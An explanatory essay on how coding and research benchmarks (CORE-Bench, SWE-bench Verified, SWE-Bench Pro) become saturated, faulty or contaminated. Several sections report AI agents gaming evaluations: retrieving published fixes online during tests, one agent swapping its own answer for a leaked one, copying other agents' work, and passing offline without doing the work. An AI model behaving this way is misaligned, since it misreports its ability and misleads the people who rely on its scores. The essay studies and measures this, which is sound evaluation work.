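A benchmark score measures agreement with stored answers, but a scientist may care more about saving time. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small randomized experiment on 20 papers that were not in CORE-Bench, half from machine learning and half from social science. Five people with master's degrees in data science each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, working with an agent on five papers and without it on the other five. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest effort setting. When working without the agent, participants could search the web but could not use generative AI.

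Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so the analysis estimated a separate effect for each paper and each person:

log(duration) = paper effect + person effect + 0.75 if working without the agent

Sessions without the agent took about 2.1 times as long as sessions with it (e^0.75 ≈ 2.1). The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true difference is probably larger than the estimate, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the 25 with an agent did. Sessions with an agent were no less successful, with 18 of 25 matching the published result, compared with 15 of 25 for people working alone.

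In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help after the person started it, so working with it often meant watching it. The five participants also co-wrote the paper and knew which condition they were in. This could have affected how hard they worked, although random assignment and published session logs provide some protection.

Most benchmarks lack this kind of evidence about an outcome outside the benchmark. It supports the idea that an agent with a high CORE-Bench score can be useful for real reproduction work. It cannot show that a higher score predicts a bigger saving, because only one system took part. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several agents whose scores differ.

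A much larger experiment found no benefit from using AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that reproduced social science papers and looked for errors in them. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams assisted by ChatGPT 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead 37%. The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors.

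The two results are compatible. Assistance can hardly raise a success rate of 94%, but it can still save time. A coding agent that installs software and runs programs itself is also a different tool from a chatbot. However, the larger experiment exposes a gap in CORE-Bench, where an agent can get full marks by faithfully running code that contains a serious mistake.

### Should a saturated benchmark be retired?

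Researchers usually respond to a benchmark at its ceiling by building a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues call this "retire-and-replace" and argue that it discards useful information. Once agents pass nearly every task, testers can find the faults in the remaining tasks, compare costs, and study reliability and scaffolds. On CORE-Bench v1.1, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4%, the same as GPT-5.4 at high effort, and cost about 60% less. Five Codex CLI systems passed 93% of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell as more commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether their answers were correct.

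The argument for replacing the benchmark starts with the fact that easy tasks reveal little about ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of informative questions in a fixed test shrinks as models improve. Desai and colleagues used a formula from educational testing in which the information from a task is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. A task with a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25, and one with a 97.4% chance provides 0.025. At 97.4%, all 39 tasks together provide about as much information about ability as four tasks at 50%.

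*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark when it is released. The best score on CORE-Bench started at 21% and reached the ceiling in less than 15 months. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that designers have to give up at least one convenient feature, such as easy grading or short tasks, to find tasks that models still struggle with. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best model scored around 40%.

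Replacing a benchmark also takes work. *EvalSafetyGap* lists writing a new test, persuading people to adopt it and agreeing on how to run it. The paper also treats as unproven the popular belief that benchmarks stop being useful sooner than they used to.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, meaning that the scores of the top five models were too close to distinguish. But that count depends on their formula, which replaces the number of questions with its square root and so treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. Scores of 92% and 90% on a 10,000-question test differ by about five standard errors, yet the formula would classify the test as highly saturated. This problem does not change the result for CORE-Bench v1.1, whose top five scores are still indistinguishable when the formula uses all 39 tasks.

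Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be a good sign, because scores clustered near the top of a valid test mean that models have mastered the task. If the test is too small or too narrow, though, the clustering may hide real differences between models, and the test needs revision or expansion.

Nadgir and colleagues are most persuasive about cost and faults in the test. Their case about reliability is weaker, because an agent that nearly always passes is almost automatically consistent, and it fails too rarely to show whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong. The most striking scaffold result also came from a system that passed only half the tasks, well below the ceiling.

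*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists saturation and a high error rate as grounds for retiring a test, and CORE-Bench Hard had both. Nadgir and colleagues compromised by examining the old test before replacing it with a version in which nearly two-thirds of the tasks are new or edited. A harder successor written without that examination could easily have repeated the mistake of leaving answers in the supplied files.

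## SWE-bench Verified and remembered answers

Some CORE-Bench tasks included the answers in the supplied files. The answers to SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, have been on the public web for years, so a model may have learned them during training. After the benchmark's release in 2024, AI companies made its scores a standard part of their model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and contamination. The two problems are connected because a model that remembers the original fix may pass a test that rejects other correct fixes.

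### How a bug report becomes a task

Each task starts with a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a programmer later fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, contains both the fix and tests for it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark uses them:

1. The agent receives the text of the report, called an issue, and the project's code from just before the fix.
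2. It edits the code without seeing the tests or the original fix.
3. The grader runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, which show whether the agent has solved the problem.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, which show whether the agent has broken something else.
5. The agent passes the task only if its code passes every test in both groups.

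The original fix is the reference solution, but an agent does not have to match it. Any fix that works should pass if the tests check only what the issue asks for.

Many tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, checked for more than that. In one task, a user had noticed that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored an option called "copy". The hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see.

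OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how prone the tests were to rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left roughly 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these, keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible and picking the rest at random.

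GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

The resulting test is fairly narrow. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a web framework, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have therefore had many chances to learn both the projects and the fixes. OpenAI warned of likely contamination when it released the benchmark.

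### Narrow tests and wide tests

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

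| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which accept only a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has a narrow test. The issue reports that Pylint's diagram program ignores type hints, which are notes in code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The original programmer solved this partly by writing a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the test file crashes before testing anything.

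One example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Three reviewers missed these faults in 2024, probably because it is hard to read a test and think of every correct solution it would reject. The audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks.

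Tests can also be too lenient, so a score can be too high even if the model has not memorized any answers. Brand and Denain cite research in which some model-written fixes passed the supplied tests but introduced new bugs.

### Is 84% the highest honest score?

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks (0.594 × 138), or 16.4% of the 500. If an agent could not pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be:

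(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

This bound is rough and could be too high or too low. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so an agent might pass some of them without remembering the answer. A programmer might well choose the name `get_annotation` without having seen it, and an agent that tested SymPy's function thoroughly might find and fix all three problems. Such passes would raise the bound. But OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently, and o3 may have solved some of those with the help of memory, which would lower the bound.

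Reviewers also disagree about how many tasks are faulty. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% were. They started with 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They raised the estimate to 10% to allow for faults in tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. A system could then legitimately score at most 90% to 95%.

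Later models scored well above 84%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card in April 2026, and R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Mythos Preview must have passed more than 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered faulty, even if it passed all 418 others. The score alone does not show whether many of those 82 tasks can be passed honestly or the model had information that the tasks did not include.

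### What models remembered under questioning

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure for each task was:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the original fix and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw details of the task out of the other model, and it could change its approach after each reply. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer.
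3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the reply added to what GPT-5 had supplied, from "none" to "strong".
4. For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The identifier and part of the issue's title | The location of a Django fix and its new condition, which skips a database query if the username or the password is missing |
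| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and a summary of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library | The file, the function, a programmer's comment word for word, and the four lines of code below it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier | The substance of a Django issue about usernames and the exact lines of the fix, with line numbers |

Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without contamination, because nothing in the prompt mentioned usernames. GPT-5.2's hint included half of the condition, that the query should not happen when the username is missing, but did not mention the password. GPT-5.2 could still have learned the whole condition without seeing the benchmark or the pull request, because every copy of Django from after the fix contains it.

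Claude's answer is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. The lines it quoted were in Astropy until the fix deleted them, so an agent taking the test would find them in the files it received. Claude had evidently seen Astropy's source code, but the quotation does not show that it had seen the fix, since GPT-5 had already explained in its question that the change stopped an automatic conversion.

OpenAI's examples show that models remember some tasks, but not how many they remember. To find out, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*) had human experts question the models. The experts divided each issue description into pieces, ordered from most general to most specific. They gave a model the task's identifier and the first few pieces, without access to any code, and revealed more in each round. They compared each reply with the hidden fix and tests and noted any specific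 detail that was not in the prompt.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled content from the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

The 65% is limited evidence of memory because it includes tasks in which the model named only the right file or function, which models can often do without having seen the task. In an earlier experiment, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), models had to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. An issue often contains a function name or an error message that suggests where to look, so a model can be right about half the time without knowing the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues don't report a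 comparable test on new tasks, so it is unclear how much of their 65% is inference. The 18% is better evidence of memory, although a model might guess a very short fix.

### How memory helps with a faulty test

OpenAI first suspected its own models of remembering answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task was to change Django, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had possibly added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. It also included statements that the task's code came from shortly before then and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

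GPT-5.2 used its knowledge of later versions of Django to work out what the tests would require. Even a more skilled programmer who had only the issue and the old code could not have been sure of the name. This matters more as models improve, because once the leading models pass nearly all of the fair tasks, the differences between their scores come mainly from the unfair ones, where memory helps most.

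This is a strong reason to distrust small differences near the top of the ranking. OpenAI writes that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, but the size of the effect is harder to tell because its article gives no pass rates for remembered and unremembered tasks.

### Does recall raise the score?

A model that remembers a fix may be able to solve the task without it. Anthropic describes a run in which Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution, and only then seemed to recall the original fix, whose helper functions it copied exactly. If the model's own solution would have passed, recalling the fix did not affect the score.

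OpenAI's questioning was also a deliberate search, like the searches for the prompt format that lowers a model's score most. Over fifteen turns, a questioning model that already has the answer can draw out details that would never come up while an agent is fixing a bug.

Suppose a model can recall the fixes for 90 of the 500 tasks, or 18%. If it would solve 80% of those 90 without recall, recall can add at most 18 solved tasks, or 3.6 percentage points. If it would solve only 30% without recall, recall can add up to 63 tasks, or 12.6 points. Experiments on recall estimate how many fixes the model remembers, but not how many of those tasks it would have solved anyway.

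Whether all of this memory should count as contamination is also debatable. A programmer who has worked on Django for years will fix its bugs faster than a newcomer, and few people would call that cheating. A model's familiarity with Django is useful to a company that builds websites with it, but makes the score too optimistic for a company whose code is private. Remembering the exact fix for a test question helps neither company, because neither needs that bug fixed again.

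### Three ways to estimate the gain

One way to check for remembered answers is to test the model on tasks newer than the model. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds recent GitHub issues. All 110 date from after the model's release, so it cannot have seen them in training. But the gap of nearly 30 points doesn't measure how much memory contributed, because the new tasks may be harder. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's reviewers had selected clear issues, most of them with quick fixes.

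Another approach is to disguise the existing tasks while keeping the underlying bugs the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". Software translated the agent's commands back to the real names, so the original tests still worked.

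| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The other models took all 500.

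Rewording the issue had little or no effect, so these agents were not relying on its exact text. Changing the names had a much larger effect. With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points and agents took 62% to 116% more actions. In the two models the researchers analyzed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. On one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and still submitted the same fix.

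These drops are the most direct estimate of how much familiarity helps, but they do not isolate the effect of remembered answers. Changing the names also removes the benefit of ordinary knowledge about how Django works. It may even make the code harder for a newcomer to understand, since "QuerySet" hints at what the code does while "LedgerSuite" is misleading. But an agent might recognize Django despite the new names and still recall the fix.

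As a check, the researchers made the same changes to the 110 new tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed the same. This suggests that the changes do not make unfamiliar code much harder to fix. However, the model solved only 19 of those tasks. If it had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small. A sharper test would compare how much one model's score drops on tasks it could recall and on tasks it could not. If memory of the answers causes the drop, it should be larger on the recalled tasks.

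A cheaper approach is to compare the agent's code with the original fix. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did this for their own benchmark. Their measure was the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = lines that both versions add ÷ all the different lines that either version adds

A model that copied the original would score close to 1 on the index. On code-reorganization tasks that the agents passed, the index averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing it was between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded from these scores that the agents had written their solutions independently, although they accept that this does not rule out contamination.

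They describe the agents as sharing a third to a half of their added lines with the original, but that understates the overlap. If two versions each add 100 lines and share 68, they contain 132 different lines in total, and the index is 68 ÷ 132 = 0.52. An index of 0.51 therefore means that about two-thirds of the lines match, and 0.35 means about half. Some overlap is unavoidable because many tasks specify the functions that the new code must provide. An average can also hide a few copied solutions among many that were not copied.

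Similarity is even less informative on SWE-bench Verified, where the original fixes for the quickest tasks change only about five lines on average. The Django fix that Gemini recalled replaces one symbol in a search pattern, so an agent that solved the problem independently could easily write the same line. A model can also benefit from memory without copying any code, for example if it remembers only that the tests will look for `edit_only` and works out the rest itself.

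### Who still reports the score

OpenAI also asked other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

Anthropic kept reporting the score and added two checks for memorized solutions. In the first, a Claude model compares each patch with the original fix and estimates the probability that the agent had memorized the fix. Anthropic instructs it to ignore overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. In the second, a simpler program looks for copied comments. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models being compared, Anthropic treats the task as possibly memorized and recalculates every model's score without it.

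Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on the full SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic applied the filter to this benchmark and two related ones. At the filter's reference setting, which removes 8% to 15% of the tasks, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorized some of the harder tasks.

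The conclusion is reasonable for the lead over Opus 4.6, especially since Mythos Preview also improved on Anthropic's private tests. But a lead can remain after filtering even if memory has inflated both models' scores. The filter also depends on similarity to the original fix, so it can miss a model that remembered one required name and wrote the rest itself. A more direct check would be to read the logs of successful runs on the tasks OpenAI found faulty and see where the agent got the details that the issue left out.

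Raghavendra and colleagues write that Anthropic leaves the flagged tasks out of its headline scores, but according to Anthropic's document, Mythos Preview's 93.9% covers all 500 tasks. The blogger ddxgz made a similar point about Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench Pro score in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*. Anthropic said that the model's lead held up without the flagged tasks, but it published the unfiltered score and did not identify the tasks.

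Even unfiltered scores do not always cover the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score came from 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 489, because some tasks did not run properly on the developers' systems. Epoch AI uses 484. It expects the effect to be negligible, and calculates that leaving out the same tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard by 0.1 points.

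## SWE-Bench Pro and answers looked up during the test

An agent with web access can look for a fix while it works, so new tasks are less of a safeguard for agents than they were for chatbots. A bug reported last week cannot be in a model's training data, but if a programmer has already fixed it, an agent may find the fix online.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, called this problem search-time contamination. They ran three web-research agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. One agent reached a wrong answer, compared it with the one it had found, and submitted the found answer instead.

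Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, because questions with leaked answers might just be easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, leaks on 3% of the questions would add only about half a point to the overall score (0.03 × 15 = 0.45). But Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaks. The agents also did worse on HLE when they could use only pages from before the exam's release, although newer pages can also contain legitimate information.

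### Three levels of leakage

An agent can find a page about a benchmark without finding the benchmark's answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of contamination and use a different method to detect each.

| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result that points to a dataset site, an exam-question site or a page named after the benchmark | Software matches the web addresses against known patterns |
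| Question context | A page with the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer | Software measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the correct answer | A language model reads the page and judges whether it gives the answer away |

On one set of questions that people had also labeled, the model judge found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

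Wang, Zhang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. Only explicit answers consistently helped it. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent had the right answer 19% of the time when it came across a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% understates its ability because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet proposed an answer. Metadata alone was a poor sign of cheating. For questions that led to suspicious search results, accuracy was higher on four of the six sets and lower on the other two.

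The study reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 medical questions from HLE. This seems to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 (24.8%) and on the 77 with no suspicious search results (20.8%). The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, so copying can have added at most 2 points unless the detector missed some cases. The other questions with suspicious results may have been easier than those 77.

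MedMCQA has a larger sample, since the agent found explicit answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the rest, which suggests that finding answers raised its overall score by about 2.5 points (0.243 × 10.2). The true figure could be higher, because an agent searches longer on questions it finds hard and so has more chances to find a leaked answer.

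Exposure to answers can also be common without affecting the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

### The cleaner successor

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro*, a coding benchmark, to resist contamination. They took its 731 public tasks from 11 projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected the licenses to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but the licenses do not stop an agent from looking up answers on public web pages during the test.

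The tasks were also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. The original fixes in SWE-Bench Pro change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas about a third of those in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues added written requirements to each task, along with the names of any functions the tests use, so that good solutions would not fail the tests over unstated details.

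GPT-5 had the best score in the original paper, 23.3%. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. The best public score rose to 80.3% within eight months of the first results.

Better models were only part of the reason. The original paper ran every model in one standard scaffold, while companies usually report scores from their own. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a scaffold with only a command line. CAIS had blocked the ways it knew agents could look up existing fixes, so lookup probably does not explain that gap.

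### An audit finds 30% of the tasks broken

In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended five months earlier. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

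The audit found four main faults. Some tests demanded details that the instructions did not specify, some instructions left out requirements, and some instructions were misleading. These three faults can make a good solution fail. The fourth fault, tests that check too little, lets an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%.

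If good solutions failed every broken task, the highest honest score would be about 70%, yet the best public score was 80.3%. As on SWE-bench Verified, an agent may pass some broken tasks without outside help, and tests that check too little even make a task easier. Agents may also have found the original fixes, which pass even the most unreasonable test because the test was built around them. OpenAI's audit looked for faults in the tasks and did not measure how often agents found the original fixes.

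### Repairing or removing 480 tasks

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or test environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
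| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 changed tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only grading files, for example so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection. Some of those tasks had already been graded correctly. The other 257 tasks make up 35% of the benchmark, close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers found.

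AI agents did much of the search for faulty tasks. One agent compared every task's instructions with its tests and original fix. Four strong systems also attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the system or the task caused each failure. Together these checks flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three software engineers then spent 404 hours deciding which flags were right. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most of which had been flagged because their instructions supposedly gave the solution away.

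One faulty task asks the agent for code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the code cannot read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. For a folder called "Sample.app", the hidden test requires "Sample", but the instructions did not mention removing ".app". Agents reasonably returned "Sample.app" and failed. After an engineer added the missing detail, all five systems in a comparison solved the task, which none of them had solved before.

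An engineer who edits instructions like these already knows the answer, and so may not notice that something is still missing. Dan and colleagues therefore used blind re-implementation:

1. One engineer edits the instructions.
2. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor its fix, writes a solution from the edited text.
3. The grader runs the hidden tests on that solution.
4. The edit goes into the benchmark only if the solution passes.

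This check is good for finding missing requirements, because the second engineer does not know the fix and so cannot use it to fill gaps. It is less useful for finding other faults. One passing solution does not prove that the tests would accept every correct solution, and instructions that gave too much away would make the second engineer's job easier.

Dan and colleagues left the tests unchanged, except for adding one check to one task. They argue that weakening a test to match the instructions changes what the benchmark measures. For instance, if they had changed the expected answer to "Sample.app", the task would have rewarded behavior other than what the project's programmers wanted. As a result, they had to discard tasks whose tests were at fault, including 33 that checked too little.

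### What was the copying worth?

During the repair, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those successes held up:

351 − 237 = 114 tasks lost

114 ÷ 731 = 15.6% of the benchmark

The model had therefore copied fixes for nearly half of the benchmark's tasks, but it could solve about two-thirds of those tasks without copying. Counting every copied fix as an undeserved point would greatly overstate how much copying raised its score.

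Some of the 114 losses may be ordinary variation, since an agent that solves a task once can fail it on the next attempt. Results from a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, give an idea of how many. Dan and colleagues report that when the project's makers blocked lookups, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Ordinary variation should produce similar numbers of changes in both directions, so it probably explains only about 15 of the 186.

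Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, found a similar loss. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor restricted web access and removed the projects' later history from the files. Opus had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14.1 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

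Lookup also distorts comparisons between models. Under the restrictions, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer and GPT-5.4 were practically tied with open access, at 79.2% and 79.0%, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.6 points under the restrictions. Lookup exaggerated the benefit of extra effort too. With open access, Opus 4.8 scored 11.7 points higher at its maximum effort setting than at its lowest, but only 7.7 points higher under the restrictions.

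### Which agents look for the fix?

Lookup rates vary widely between studies. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past SWE-bench Verified runs, in which agents had internet access. Of the five models it checked, only OpenAI's o3 had solved tasks by reading a newer version of the code, and only twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their trials on the same benchmark. Liu and Han discarded these runs and started again offline.

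The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents look things up more often. Jain's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 is consistent with this, but in Dan and colleagues' tests with the network open, the newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs. The standing instructions probably matter too. Jain found that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so an instruction can change how contaminated a score is even if it does not mention the internet.

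Training may also encourage the habit. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) examined 24,000 runs by base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants or agents. These models tried to use the network in only 0.6% of runs. Liu and Han's 71% comes from different models in a different scaffold, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

Hiding a task's origin does not reliably stop agents from finding the answer. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation, hid the identity of its source projects. In an earlier version of the benchmark, agents still retrieved the original change in 31% of runs. In another 6%, they copied from the work of other agents that had used the same computer, so an agent can find answers without going online.

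### Two errors in opposite directions

Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro made scores too low. In Dan and colleagues' table, 403 of the changed tasks had faults that could cause a correct solution to fail, and only 56 had faults that made the task easier. Looking up answers during the test raised scores. The old scores therefore contained errors in both directions, and a score could look about right because the errors offset each other.

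Faulty tests and copied fixes do not offset each other equally for every agent. Suppose 25 of 100 tasks have tests that only the original fix can pass. A strong agent that never looks anything up solves 92% of the tasks correctly, but it gets credit only for the 69 it solves among the 75 sound tasks. A weaker agent solves 80% of the sound tasks and copies the fix for the other 25, so it scores 60 + 25 = 85. The weaker agent leads by 16 points because the faulty tests reject the strong agent's correct solutions and accept the copied fixes.

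Fixing only one problem can also produce misleading scores. If testers had blocked the internet without repairing the tasks, scores would have fallen, and correct solutions would still have failed. Repairing the tasks but leaving the internet open would have raised scores further, and they would still have counted copied fixes.

### Scores on the repaired benchmark

For V2, Dan and colleagues removed the later fix from the task's files and limited the agent's network access during a run to the model that powers it. Even offline, some agents found other ways to pass without doing the work, so the grader now tests each submission in a fresh copy of the environment.

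The researchers also picked out 51 hard tasks. The table shows eight of the eleven systems they tested.

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
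| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

None of the 642 tasks is impossible, since each was solved by at least one system. The high scores also confirm that faulty tasks had been lowering agents' results. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested on the old version had failed the same 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

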